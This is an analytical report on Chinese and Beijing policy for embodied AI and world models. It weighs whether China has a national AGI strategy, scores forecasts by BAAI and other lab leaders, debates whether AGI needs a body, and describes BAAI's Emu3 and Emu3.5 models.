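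The final plan of February 2025 reduced the goal to a short phrase. The city would build a group of new research platforms by 2027 for "world-model simulation, data collection, pilot verification and open scenario testing". These platforms would support at least 100 organisations.

In March 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that Beijing would use open competitions and similar methods to find developers for robot brains, skill libraries and chips. Han Jian, who heads the science commission's information technology division, said that new-type research institutions would build the data-collection platform and that the city expected to release 3 million data items by the end of the year. BAAI and BIGAI are institutions of this type. But Han's plan for the data platform doesn't show who would build the simulator.

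The most obvious place to look for the recipient is the science commission's list of 49 proposed awards for 2025 in information and communications technology. Two of the projects have "world model" in the title. Peking University was to study a unified world model for different kinds of robots and how they can work together safely. Tsinghua University was to study how a trustworthy world model could let embodied systems improve themselves. Beijing Jiaotong University had a related project on a 3D world simulator, but it was meant for creating content and predicting behaviour.

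None of these titles describes a shared platform for at least 100 organisations, and neither BAAI nor BIGAI is among the recipients. The start-up GigaAI is listed as a partner in a Tsinghua-led project on general-purpose robots. The list gives no funding amounts, so readers can't use it to tell a large platform from a professor's two-year study.

The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center is another candidate. It built WoW, an embodied world model that briefly led the data-generation ranking in an international challenge, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Embodied World Model for Humanoid Robots Tops Industrial Data Engine Leaderboard* (2026). Generating data is one of the two uses in the draft, and a joint public centre would be well suited to hosting shared tools. But the centre's project on the 2025 list is for robots that inspect electrical substations, and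 the government's article doesn't connect WoW with the platform.

The evidence leads from a complaint to a task, then to a phrase, and then to several organisations doing related work. The city may have paid for the platform through another programme or split it among several recipients, or there may be no single platform. The two university projects are the best evidence that the city's interest in world models reached researchers, though their titles don't show whether the professors were responding to the plan or would have proposed the same work anyway.

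The commission steered research more directly in a later list, from September 2026, which proposed awards for projects built on FlagOS, BAAI's open-source software for running AI models on different makes of chip. One of them is a GigaAI project on efficient world action models. GigaAI would get public support for its research and in return work with FlagOS. BAAI benefits even if it receives no award itself, because each project gives its software another user.

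### Did labs or officials move first?

The labs seem to have taken up world models before the government did. BAAI committed to them in 2024. Beijing's consultation draft is the earliest of these government texts to make a world model a task. It is undated but must be older than the final plan of February 2025. Another official document may have used the term earlier, but MIIT's priority in 2023 was a brain based on large models, so the draft's emphasis on world models was still a change.

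Although BAAI was first, officials may have got the idea elsewhere. OpenAI had presented its video generator Sora as a step towards simulating the physical world in February 2024, and Chinese researchers had followed it closely. The draft proposes a video generator with physical laws built in, which is closer to Sora than to the mixture of language-centred and compressed models that BAAI now favours. The officials who wrote the draft knew BAAI well, since they list its annual conference among the events that Beijing should use to attract international partners. They could have heard about world models there or from almost anyone else working in AI that year.

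The labs' influence on the 2023 measures may have been greater. The three "new paths" in that document were general agents, embodied AI and brain-like AI. BIGAI was already working on general agents. According to Hannas and colleagues, Huang Tiejun, a former director of BAAI, names three paths to AGI: embodied models, brain emulation and large models trained on big data. The city had supported both labs for years by then and could easily have asked them what to put in the document. But Huang may have made these remarks after the measures came out, in which case the measures could have influenced him.

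Companies have changed official plans more visibly. Liang Hongjun, deputy head of the division responsible for smart manufacturing at Beijing's economy bureau, told the Beijing Daily that work on the November 2026 plan had begun at the start of the year. Developers were then opening many training sites where people operate humanoid robots to record data. By the second half of the year they were rethinking how to build these sites, and Liang said the bureau had responded by backing newer methods, including recording people's work from a first-person view without a robot. If the bureau had finished the plan in the spring, it might have told companies to build more training sites of a kind they were about to abandon.

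BAAI's REAL evaluation system also fits this pattern. The November plan calls for a neutral system for testing embodied models, with tasks set by the organisations that will use the robots. BAAI launched REAL 13 days after the bureau published the plan, so work on it must have started long before then.

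## Whether China has a national strategy for AGI

China has a national policy for embodied AI. It is less clear whether it also has a strategy for AGI, because government plans mostly promote robots as a source of growth, and most of the people who describe robots as a path to AGI are scientists. Analysts who have read many of the same documents disagree about whether this amounts to a national AGI strategy.

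In a December 2025 report for CSET, Hannas and colleagues make the fullest case that China is pursuing both goals at once. A factory robot earns money and also gathers the experience of the physical world that they think a general intelligence needs. They see a precedent in "one body, two wings", a Chinese plan for brain research in which revenue from medical treatments pays for neuroscience aimed at more advanced AI. Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, goes further and calls AGI a top-priority Party project.

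Reports from two other think tanks put industry first. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, lists five goals: growth, help with an ageing population, a stronger military, economic leverage over other countries, and AGI. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), from MERICS, describes the technology mainly as a way to spread AI through the economy. It lists AGI among the perceived benefits, with "possibly" in brackets.

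The reports are not independent. MERICS's endnote for this list cites only CSET and Carnegie. Carnegie places AGI under the heading "What Beijing Hopes to Achieve", but its text attributes the goal to "some key Chinese thought leaders". Its examples are Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor whom Hannas and colleagues also quote, and a 2024 report co-written by a research academy under MIIT. The academy's report is better evidence of official thinking than a professor's article. Carnegie also relies on it for the growth and ageing goals, but those have far more support elsewhere. Xi Jinping has argued since 2012 that digital technology should serve the "real economy" of goods and essential services, which is reason enough to back robots even without believing in AGI.

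### A term with two meanings

Much of the disagreement stems from the term 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Hannas and Chang, interviewed by Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, trace it to the AI researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it as the Chinese equivalent of AGI. They have studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that authors use it interchangeably with "AGI", often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

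That is good evidence of what scientists mean by the term, but some officials have clearly used it more loosely. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia hosted a competition for innovative applications of 通用人工智能, which drew more than 120 companies. Days later Anhui province co-hosted another, with more than 300 teams and subsidies for some winners that moved there. Johnson counts both as steps towards AGI. But nobody had an AGI to apply in 2023, so the organisers almost certainly meant something that already existed, such as large language models. The claim by Hannas and colleagues that people in China use the term "universally" in the AGI sense is therefore too strong.

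National documents are harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, told officials to take the development of 通用人工智能 seriously, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) translates the term as "artificial general intelligence", while Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* uses "general artificial intelligence". The first translation would mean that China's leaders endorsed human-level AI five months after the release of ChatGPT, while the second would mean that they recognized large models were important.

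An article in the Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, later explained the term. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, takes the article as support for the weaker meaning, because it contrasts general AI with specialised AI that can do only particular tasks. However, the passage that Chan quotes also describes general AI as "strong AI" with a human-like ability to generalise, which is close to AGI. The newspaper's example is a system that combines text, images and speech and applies its knowledge to new tasks. That could describe a human-level AI or, on an optimistic view, the chatbots of 2023. Heide reports that the city of Beijing followed up with measures on computing power, data and large models. These would have been a sensible start under either meaning, so officials may not have needed to choose between them.

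The most important sentence is in the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), says the country will encourage innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". If Xinhua's translation is right, China's main planning document makes AGI a subject of state-backed research and mentions it alongside embodied AI, much as CSET would expect. If the term instead means general-purpose AI, the plan calls for more versatile models, a goal few governments would object to.

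The plan probably means AGI, at least in the loose sense of something well beyond today's systems. It uses the verb "explore", and China already has plenty of general-purpose models and doesn't need to look for a path to them. Wu Zhaohui also used very similar words as a vice-minister of science in March 2024. According to Hannas and colleagues, he wanted China to explore several ways of developing AGI, including embodied intelligence and groups of cooperating machines. However, the plan's next sentence supports the weaker meaning. It calls for general large models and industry-specific ones to develop together, and there 通用 just means "not specialised".

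The draft plan weakens one of Chan's arguments, that AGI was largely missing from central policy. Chan wrote this in February 2026, less than three weeks before the draft came out. Johnson, and Hannas and colleagues, also published before the draft, so they could not cite the sentence in it that is now the best official support for their view.

Still, it is half a sentence in a very long document, with no definition of AGI and no deadline. When the government wants a measurable result, it sets numerical targets with dates. The State Council's AI+ document, for example, calls for applications such as AI agents and new smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

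### How much Johnson reads into the documents

Johnson also treats those adoption targets as evidence, arguing that AI+ "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". But AI+ doesn't mention AGI directly, as Chan points out, and a country could meet a target for using agents even if those agents were far short of human level.

Much of the Jamestown case also infers an AGI goal from language that does not mention AGI. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term in a 2018 speech on AI, but infers an ambition to build AGI from Xi's call for disruptive breakthroughs at the frontier. In June 2025 MIIT discussed using "general large models" (通用大模型) and industry-specific ones in manufacturing. The Chinese term is an ordinary name for models such as DeepSeek's, but Johnson concludes from the discussion that the government had written AGI into national industrial strategy.

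At the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for work on basic theory as well as applications. Johnson sees a "tacit endorsement" of AGI in this. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, however, Helen Toner of CSET noted that the official summary did not mention AGI, superintelligence, or even large language models. The headline of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) included the instruction to "be strongly oriented toward applications".

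Johnson can fit all of this into one strategy, in which frontier research builds AGI while applications pay for it and keep the Party popular. But if research, applications and silence all count in favour of the theory, it is hard to think of a policy that would count against it. There is firmer evidence that the state funds research under the name of AGI. The education ministry also backed BIGAI, and in 2024 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute opened a centre for AGI software. Neither shows that this research is central to the state's plans.

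### What CSET counted

Hannas and colleagues use three kinds of evidence: statements by scientists, a policy timeline and counts of academic papers.

They present ten entries from leading scientists as "a sample", without explaining how they chose them. Six of the quoted entries mention AGI. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University, for example, call the lack of physical interaction a bottleneck on the path to it. Wang Yequan of BAAI and a co-author write that embodied AI is widely seen as either an essential route to AGI or part of its definition. The other four praise embodied AI, or criticise language models, without naming AGI. The list does show that prominent people in China hold this view, but a list of supporters can't establish the "broad consensus" that the report infers from it. A survey could, or a search that also looked for dissenters. Several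 of those quoted also work on robots, and so have a professional reason to think robots matter. (Whether they are right is a separate question, for the next section.)

The timeline has 17 entries from May 2023 to October 2025. It is strong evidence that governments took up embodied AI, but only five entries, as CSET describes them, refer to AGI or general AI:

- Beijing's 2023 measures
- a remark by the computer scientist Andrew Yao at a Shanghai conference
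- a 2024 guide to grading embodied intelligence
- the conclusions of a 2025 academic conference
- Shanghai's April 2025 project call

None of the five comes from the Central Committee, the premier or a ministry. The Shanghai call, whose tasks begin with robots, can be read as an AGI programme or an AI programme, depending on how its title is translated. CSET uses "AGI Innovation Tasks" in its main text and "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Tasks" in an endnote for the same list of tasks.

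The CSET team counted papers by searching several databases of English- and Chinese-language research from January 2022 to September 2025 for five phrases, such as "embodied AI" and 具身智能, in titles and abstracts. They kept papers with at least one author at an institution in China. The quarterly total rose steadily from the second quarter of 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua came first with 43 papers, ahead of Peking University with 26. Nine of the top 12 institutions were in Beijing or Shanghai.

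Forty-three papers in 45 months is about one a month, which seems low for a large university that CSET considers central to the field. The search terms probably explain much of this. The search covers only papers with one of the five phrases in the title or abstract, so it would miss a paper about teaching a robot to fold towels that used none of them, but include one that mentioned "embodied AI" in passing. Some of the rise may therefore come from roboticists adopting a fashionable label for work they were already doing. BAAI, BIGAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are missing from the top 12, although seven papers were enough for twelfth place. Perhaps their researchers use other terms, or the databases credit them to universities.

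The counts show when the label spread and roughly where. They include no other country, so they can't show that China is unusually interested in embodied AI. They also can't show why the research was done, since the search didn't look for AGI and the results don't record who paid for the work. Some of the links to policy are doubtful too. Hannas and colleagues connect a brief rise in early 2023 with the opening of robot centres in Beijing and Shanghai, but by their own timeline the Beijing centre didn't open until that November.

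The report's conclusion is more cautious than its subtitle, "A Path to AGI". Hannas and colleagues admit that "embodiment per se will not lead automatically to AGI" and that much of this research may just produce more capable robots. Seven months earlier, CSET had said in its study of Wuhan that the United States and China were racing to build AGI, and that China's national government shared this goal.

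### What a strategy for AGI would look like

Chan suggests looking at what the government does. If it were racing to AGI, it would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as possible, pool the country's computing power and stop companies from giving away their best models. As of February 2026, it was limiting chip imports to protect domestic suppliers, leaving Alibaba and Tencent in charge of their own data centres, and promoting open models. The promotion of open models is the weakest evidence against a race, because DeepSeek releases its models openly and its founder says that AGI is the company's goal.

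Chan's tests check whether China is racing to AGI, and The Wire China likewise concluded in September 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". But a government could fail every test while pursuing AGI patiently, as one goal among several. A secret crash programme is also possible, but Chan doubts there is one, because a government hiding it would probably have stopped officials and company founders from talking about AGI in public.

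One test of whether China has a national strategy for AGI is to look at cases where AGI and industrial policy require different choices. Suppose a city can fund either a robot that sorts parcels reliably but can do nothing else, or one that sorts them badly but can learn unfamiliar jobs from a few demonstrations. An industrial policy would normally favour the first, because a warehouse will buy it. A strategy for AGI would at least sometimes fund the second, and keep funding it even if nobody wanted to buy it. It would also need a working definition of AGI, an agency with a budget for reaching it, and evaluations that reward learning new tasks.

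China has parts of a national strategy for AGI. The 2024 grading guide makes AGI the fifth and highest stage of embodied intelligence, but it doesn't provide funding to reach that stage. BIGAI gets public money for research with no obvious product, but it is only one institute. The main targets in the Beijing and Shanghai robot plans are for companies, robots, applications and output. A city could meet nearly all of these targets with robots that can do only the jobs they were trained for.

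China has an industrial policy for embodied AI, with some publicly funded AGI research alongside it. Carnegie and MERICS describe this mixture better than Jamestown does. CSET is right that the two goals are compatible, and factory robots may help with AGI whether or not officials planned it, but this doesn't show that China has a national strategy for AGI. According to *AI Proposals at Two Sessions*, Zhu Songchun of BIGAI asked for such a strategy in March 2023, proposing that China treat AGI as a new "two bombs, one satellite". In the Five-Year Plan three years later, the government promised to "explore" AGI.

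## What the labs predict, and how far the predictions hold

The labs' leaders describe the path to AGI in more detail than the government does, but they seldom give dates. Most of the dates come from BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, who spoke to several outlets around the academy's June 2026 conference, including 36Kr (邱), 北京日报 and the technology news site TMTPost (*智源王仲远：世界模型是通往物理AGI之桥*). BAAI also publishes an annual list of ten technology trends. *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势* (Bo, 2026) gives the 2026 list in full. For comparison, the table adds two forecasts made in June 2024 by Zhang Yaqin, who heads Tsinghua AIR, a university institute for AI industry research.

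| Forecast | Made by | Due | What would show it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots get beyond demonstrations and into real industrial and service work | BAAI, January 2026 | End of 2026 | Robots still mostly giving demonstrations |
| Business AI makes a "V-shaped" recovery from disappointment | BAAI, January 2026 | Second half of 2026 | Unclear, as BAAI names no measure |
| BAAI gets its own approach to world models to work (a hope) | Wang, June 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | No working model by the end of 2028 |
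| World models become robots' brains, which may take three years or longer | Wang, June 2026 | Mid-2029 or later | Only an earlier success |
| World models become a major disruption in AI | Wang, June 2026 | 2031 to 2036 | Little use of them by 2036 |
| New technology overturns today's main AI architectures | Zhang, June 2024 | Mid-2029 | The same architectures still dominant |
| AGI | Zhang, June 2024 | 2039 to 2044 | No AGI by 2044 |

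Wang's forecast about robot brains puts no upper limit on how long they will take, so it is more useful as a warning against impatience than as a prediction. Wang does say that such a brain would have to cope with unfamiliar situations, finish long and complex tasks, and explore on its own initiative, all of which an outside tester could check. The term "major disruption" is much vaguer, since almost any popular technology could qualify as one after ten years.

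Wang also told 邱 that world models are roughly where deep learning was in 2012. That year, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. ChatGPT came out ten years later. If world models take equally long, their ChatGPT moment will come in 2036, at the end of Wang's range.

邱's comparison with deep learning in 2012 may overstate how far world models have come. 邱 explains it by their scattered data, undecided methods and competing benchmarks, but in 2012 computer vision researchers had an accepted benchmark, and AlexNet's score on it showed them which method to adopt. World models still have neither an accepted benchmark nor a result that settles the method, so they may not have reached the same stage yet. They have far more money and computing power behind them than deep learning had then, which could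 help them reach it sooner.

### Forecasts that are already due

BAAI made its earliest forecast in this field at its 2024 conference. As Wang retold it to 邱, language models would give way to "natively unified" multimodal models, which learn from text, images and video together from the start. AI would then enter the physical world through hardware, move on to science at the microscopic scale, and finally reach "physical AGI". TMTPost's shorter version also ends in physical AGI, but makes world models a separate step and omits science. Both accounts date from June 2026, when the results of the first two years were already known.

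The forecast got the direction right, as developers built more multimodal models and investors turned to robots and world models. But the first step was easy to predict, since Google had already presented Gemini as natively multimodal in December 2023. The order was less accurate. AI for science progressed before and alongside work on robots and world models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold was predicting protein structures well in 2020, and BAAI presented a drug-discovery model at the same conference as its world models. Neither version of the sequence includes software agents, which were the other main theme of that conference. Wang told Qiu that AI coding was booming.

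The ten trends for 2026 are harder to score because most describe something that was already happening. For example, BAAI observed that standards for communication between AI agents were taking shape and that developers could still make trained models much cheaper to run. Both observations were very likely to remain true through December.

In its bolder first prediction, BAAI announced that world models were becoming the "consensus" direction for AGI and that next-state prediction might become the new paradigm. World models got a lot of attention in 2026, but at the Shanghai conference in July the companies building them couldn't agree on what they were. Wang told TMTPost in June that the systems everyone was calling world models were not true world models, which would mean that the consensus was mostly about the term.

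In the same trend, BAAI said its own WuJie models had validated the path. Five months later, Wang said BAAI's current approach, which continues the training method of one of those models, was not yet fully worked out. "Validated" was too strong a word for promising early results, which may be all BAAI meant in January.

BAAI predicted a shake-out of embodied AI companies and the use of humanoid robots in a broad range of industrial settings. The year's surge in funding is evidence against a shake-out, but not conclusive, because weak companies can still fail while investors fund strong ones. Wang's own account in June suggests the prediction about humanoid robots was partly right. Robots could sort parcels, pack goods or apply stickers in particular factories, but Wang described most embodied models as passive and limited to a single setting.

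BAAI's forecast of a V-shaped recovery in business AI has the clearest deadline of all the predictions, but it can't be scored. BAAI expected a batch of products with measurable value to spread through particular industries, without naming the products, the industries or the measure. It also didn't specify which quantity would fall and then recover.

BAAI also expected synthetic (computer-generated) training data to help developers avoid a feared shortage of good data in 2026. Models did keep improving that year, but companies rarely reveal how much of their training data is synthetic. By June, Wang was warning 邱 against relying entirely on simulated data for world models, because the people who build simulators may build them inaccurately. This is compatible with BAAI's prediction, which was that the share of synthetic data would grow, not that it would replace all other data. Still, a world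 model trained on another world model's output could also inherit its errors.

### What the other leaders expect

BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, disagrees with its director about how much remains to be done. In a 2026 interview, translated in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang argued that AGI "has already been realized to a certain extent" because today's models can do a wide variety of tasks, many of them better than most people. In his view, only a definition requiring self-awareness would exclude them. Huang's standard for AGI is lower than "the full range of intellectual tasks".

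Huang also believes that researchers have found the path, which is to apply next-token prediction to every kind of data, using a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Wang wants to replace next-token prediction with the prediction of physical states. Their disagreement is partly about wording, since a model can encode a physical state as tokens and then predict the next ones, as TMTPost says Physis-v0.1 does. But Wang expects a new paradigm, while Huang expects the existing one to continue with new data, such as measurements of molecules and materials.

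Huang used to name large models, embodied models and brain emulation as three paths to AGI, according to a news article cited by Hannas and colleagues. The article appeared in June 2023, two weeks after Beijing's measures came out. Hannas and colleagues also count Huang among the critics who doubt that improved language models can reach human-level intelligence. Either Huang has changed position since then or that label never fitted very well. Huang's new position conflicts most with Zhang's forecast that new technology will overturn Transformers and next-token prediction by about 2029, and at least one of the two will prove badly wrong within three years.

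In Shanghai, Zhou Bowen's route to AGI is "specialised generalist AI", which combines broad ability with expert skill in particular fields. Zhou set it out in the article *Building AGI through Specialized Generalist AI* (2024). In March 2026 Zhou told a forum in Beijing that AI was following three trends: the merging of general and specialised approaches, a move from solving problems to completing tasks, and a third concerning scientific discovery (GMT8 Press, *Zhou Bowen*, 2026). The first is Zhou's own proposal from 2024, now presented as the direction of the whole field. None of the three has a date or is mainly about robots. Zhou's public conversation with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at the 2025 World AI Conference was also part of a session on AGI and science (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC*, 2025). Zhou's lab has a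 team working on physical intelligence, but Zhou is a weak example of a leader who thinks AGI depends on it.

Zhu Songchun's institute, BIGAI, has the most ambitious goals but sets no deadlines for them. In its July 2026 brochure, Zhu promises agents that perceive, think, learn and cooperate in accordance with human feelings and ethics. BIGAI also wants to simulate societies, starting with companies of up to 1,000 agents and ending with a civilisation of up to 10 billion, more than the world's population. These numbers can be checked, but reaching them wouldn't show whether the agents behaved like people.

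BIGAI makes one claim that outsiders could test now, that its simulated little girl, Tongtong, has reached the intelligence of a child of five or six. But BIGAI built Tongtong, wrote the grading standard and designed the simulated rooms used for the test, so an outside examiner with unfamiliar tasks might well assign a different age.

### What a lab gains by forecasting

A lab that forecasts its own field has inside knowledge but also a lot to gain. Zhu has been open about this. In *Song-Chun Zhu*, an article translated by CSET, Yuan (2025) reports Zhu's view that the contest over AGI is also "a struggle to control the narrative". Zhu argues that AGI will come from modelling human cognition with small amounts of data, which would mean BIGAI has been on the right path since 2020. If AGI comes from ever-larger language models instead, the labs with the most chips will win, and BIGAI won't be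 among them.

BIGAI's brochure shows some of the rewards. Beijing's government mentioned Tongtong in its annual work report, and companies that grew out of the institute are raising money on the same vision. 德塔智能, which develops robot brains, has raised more than 100 million yuan at a valuation of 1.5 billion yuan before the investment. The brochure describes the company's work on world models as earlier, more advanced and more complete than that of Fei-Fei Li's team. Another company designs chips specifically for AGI, which would be unnecessary if ordinary chips turned out to be good enough. It has raised nearly 100 million yuan and invites partners to help create the next technology giant worth a trillion.

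BAAI's trend report promotes the academy less openly. Three of the ten trends feature BAAI's own work: the WuJie models, the FlagOS software and an international report on AI deception. Under another trend, the report recommends that China pool its efforts to build domestic foundation models for science, a field in which BAAI has models.

Press coverage can add to the effect of such forecasts. After the press tour of BAAI, Beijing Daily (北京日报) printed Wang's forecast alongside a Morgan Stanley estimate that world models would support industries worth $10 trillion by 2035. Wang also told the newspaper that China was at "the same starting line" as the rest of the world. That claim is attractive to a government whose companies spent years catching up in language models, but it is almost impossible to check while the field has no accepted benchmark.

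A prominent lab's forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes how the ideas of leading scientists, including Huang and Zhou, can shape Chinese policy. In the interview carried by Geopolitechs, Huang said companies avoid unproven approaches, but once BAAI has shown that one works, they will "naturally follow and invest much larger amounts of money". So if BAAI predicts a boom in world models, officials may add them to a plan, professors may put the term in their grant applications, and start-ups may follow. The boom would confirm BAAI's influence but provide little evidence about whether world models lead to AGI.

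The forecasts may still be honest. Wang's are rather cautious, and some go against BAAI's interests. Wang told 邱 that VLAs are useful now and that robots in some workplaces don't need a world model. These admissions deserve more trust than the claim about the starting line. Even so, caution about dates is easier for BAAI than for a start-up that needs to raise money this year and is tempted to promise results next year. BAAI has steady public funding and benefits when people accept that the work will take a decade.

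### Does AGI need a body?

Behind many of these forecasts is an argument that AI can't become generally intelligent without acting in the physical world. Its supporters differ in how strongly they put it. Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences whom Hannas and colleagues quote, calls embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, call it only one of the key paths. The strong version goes roughly like this:

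1. A general intelligence has to understand how the physical world works.
2. Text, images and video leave out much of what it needs to know.
3. It can learn the rest only by acting on the world and observing the results.
4. So a general intelligence needs a body.

Whether AGI has to understand the physical world depends partly on how AGI is defined. If the definition includes embodiment, as Wang Yequan of BAAI and a co-author allow, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help anyone build AGI. If AGI is defined by intellectual tasks, the claim is still plausible, because some of those tasks require physical knowledge. An engineer who designs a hinge or works out why a pump has failed needs to know how metal and water behave.

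Recordings also leave things out. Max Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Hannas and colleagues that a language model has to infer what words mean from their relations to one another, because it has no experience of the things themselves. Huang similarly argues that a robot about to run into a wall should know whether it is concrete, wood or glass, and that today's training data contains little about such properties. It is hard to say how much is missing and whether more data of the usual kinds would supply it. Huang reports that Emu3.5, a BAAI model that learned mainly from internet video, got better at predicting physical events as BAAI scaled it up. That would be progress in understanding the physical world without a body.

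The best reason to think that watching isn't enough is that people choose their actions based on things a camera may miss. Suppose a robot learns from videos of people picking up cups, and it can't see which cups are glass. The people can, so they usually grab glass cups more slowly than plastic ones.

| | Plastic cups broken | Glass cups broken | All cups broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast grab | 0 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 100 |
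| Slow grasp | 0 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 9 of 100 |

The slow grasp breaks 10% of glass cups and the fast grab breaks 30%, but the videos make the slow grasp look three times as dangerous to the robot. If the robot tried both methods on cups chosen at random, half of them glass, it would break 15% with the fast grab and 5% with the slow grasp, and would learn that the slow grasp is safer. More videos of the same kind would only make it more confident that the fast grab is safer.

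This shows that a model needs information from experiments, but it doesn't have to carry them out itself. Scientists and engineers have been writing up their experiments for centuries, and language models read the results. A model can also experiment without a body. When it runs a program and reads the error message, it has acted and seen the consequence. Since embodied AI can have a simulated body, a supporter could count a coding environment as a kind of body. The argument would still hold, but it would no longer be a reason to build robots.

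By late 2026, models trained largely on text and code had proved major theorems and were taking on software tasks that would occupy a skilled person for a day or more. These results need real reasoning, since a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. In December 2025, Hannas and colleagues still listed "limited reasoning ability" among the weaknesses of language models that made embodiment attractive. The progress since then is the strongest objection to the idea that deep reasoning requires a body, because if it did, models without one should have got stuck well before this point.

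Some Chinese developers had allowed for the possibility of reaching AGI without robots. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named three bets on AGI: mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language.

Defenders of embodiment can reply that theorems and software are unusually easy for AI to learn. A computer can check a formal proof or test a program within seconds, and a failed attempt breaks nothing. A robot learning to fold towels gets slow, noisy feedback, wears out its motors, and has to cope with friction and slippage that nobody specified in advance. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers reason like adults than perceive and move like one-year-olds, so a model that proves theorems may still be unable to carry an open cup across a room.

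That reply shows that robots need physical data to learn physical skills, which is reason enough for BAAI to work on world models. But it doesn't show that AGI needs a body unless AGI includes physical tasks such as carrying cups, and a definition based on intellectual tasks excludes them. Supporters of the stronger claim would have to show that physical experience improves thinking about other things. They could train two models on the same text and code, add a robot's experience to only one, and compare them on law, biology or mathematics. If the model with the robot's experience did clearly better, the case for embodiment would be much stronger.

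AI could also reach general intelligence before it masters the physical world, the reverse of the order BAAI predicted in 2024. A model that writes good software can already help engineers build simulators and train robot controllers, and a more capable one might solve robotics problems that people haven't been able to.

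## BAAI's models from Emu3 to RoboBrain Orca

BAAI's work on world models began with a system for making and describing pictures. Within two years the academy had moved on to models meant to predict physical states and control robots. It described the early models in detailed papers, but the main sources on the latest ones are interviews with its director, Wang Zhongyuan, and reports from launch events.

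| Model | Date | Input | Output | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | September 2024 | Text, images, video | Text, images, video | 8 billion | Text, images and video clips |
| Emu3.5 | October 2025 | Text, images | Text, images, and video through an extra decoder | 34 billion | 13 trillion tokens, mostly from internet video |
| RoboBrain 2.0 | July 2025 | Images, video, instructions | Plans and locations, as text | 7 or 32 billion | General, spatial and temporal examples |
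| Physis-v0.1 | June 2026 | Video, depth, 3D points, force and touch | Predicted physical states | Not given at launch | Not given at launch |
| RoboBrain Orca | June 2026 | Several kinds, not listed in full | Language, images, actions | Not given at launch | Includes first-person recordings, amount not given |
| Physis-V1-Preview | November 2026 | Not given at launch | Not given at launch | Nearly 2 billion | 1.2 million hours |

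### Emu3 turns pictures into tokens

Most image generators in 2024 used diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. *Emu3* (2024) describes BAAI's alternative, which generates pictures the way a language model writes, one token at a time. A separate network called a tokenizer converts an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 4,096 tokens, each chosen from a codebook of 32,768 visual patterns. A Transformer can then process these tokens like the words of a long sentence. For video, the same number of tokens covers four frames.

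BAAI trained Emu3 from scratch to minimise the usual loss of a language model, with one change:

L = −Σ wᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the actual next token. The weight w is 1 for text tokens and 0.5 for visual tokens, because pictures use so many tokens that they would otherwise dominate training. To draw a picture, Emu3 predicts visual tokens from the caption, and the tokenizer's decoder turns them into pixels.

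Five seconds of video at 24 frames per second would take 122,880 tokens, almost all of the 131,072 that Emu3 can handle at once. Many of those tokens would encode details like the pattern on a tablecloth, which a robot can usually ignore.

BAAI tested Emu3 mainly on generating and describing images. People who compared images made from 100 prompts preferred Emu3 to SDXL, a popular open model, and rated it about level with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. On GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image matches its caption, Emu3 scored 0.66, against 0.55 for SDXL, 0.67 for DALL-E 3 and 0.74 for the newer Stable Diffusion 3. Emu3 could also predict how a video would continue, but it did not take robot actions as input.

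The paper's abstract describes Emu3 as a suite of multimodal models. Wang has since called it a "native multimodal world model", according to 董雨晴 (2026), in *对话智源王仲远*. *Nature* published the work in January 2026, and Wang took this as academic recognition of BAAI's technical route, though it applied only to the first part of that route. Emu3 had shown that next-token prediction works for pictures and video as well as text, but this is little evidence of whether a robot could use it to foresee the results of its actions.

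### Emu3.5 learns from 790 years of video

BAAI collected about 63 million videos for its next model, averaging six and a half minutes each, or roughly 790 years of footage in total. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes how the team kept only selected frames, one every 3.7 seconds on average, and placed the transcribed speech between them. A cooking video might become a picture of an onion, a sentence about chopping it, and a picture of the pieces.

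Dropping most of the frames let the model learn from minutes of activity instead of seconds, but it also removed most fast motion. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so two neighbouring frames will usually show it on the table and then in pieces on the floor. A model can learn from such data that cups break when they fall, but very little about how they fall. BAAI also used shorter clips at one frame per second, which is still too slow to show much of the fall.

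The team says that Emu3.5 "natively predicts the next state across vision and language", but its training objective is the same as Emu3's, including the half weight for visual tokens. At this stage, "next-state prediction" meant predicting the next selected frame and the accompanying text, token by token. BAAI initialised Emu3.5 from Qwen3, a language model made by Alibaba, so some of its knowledge about the world came from Alibaba's text training.

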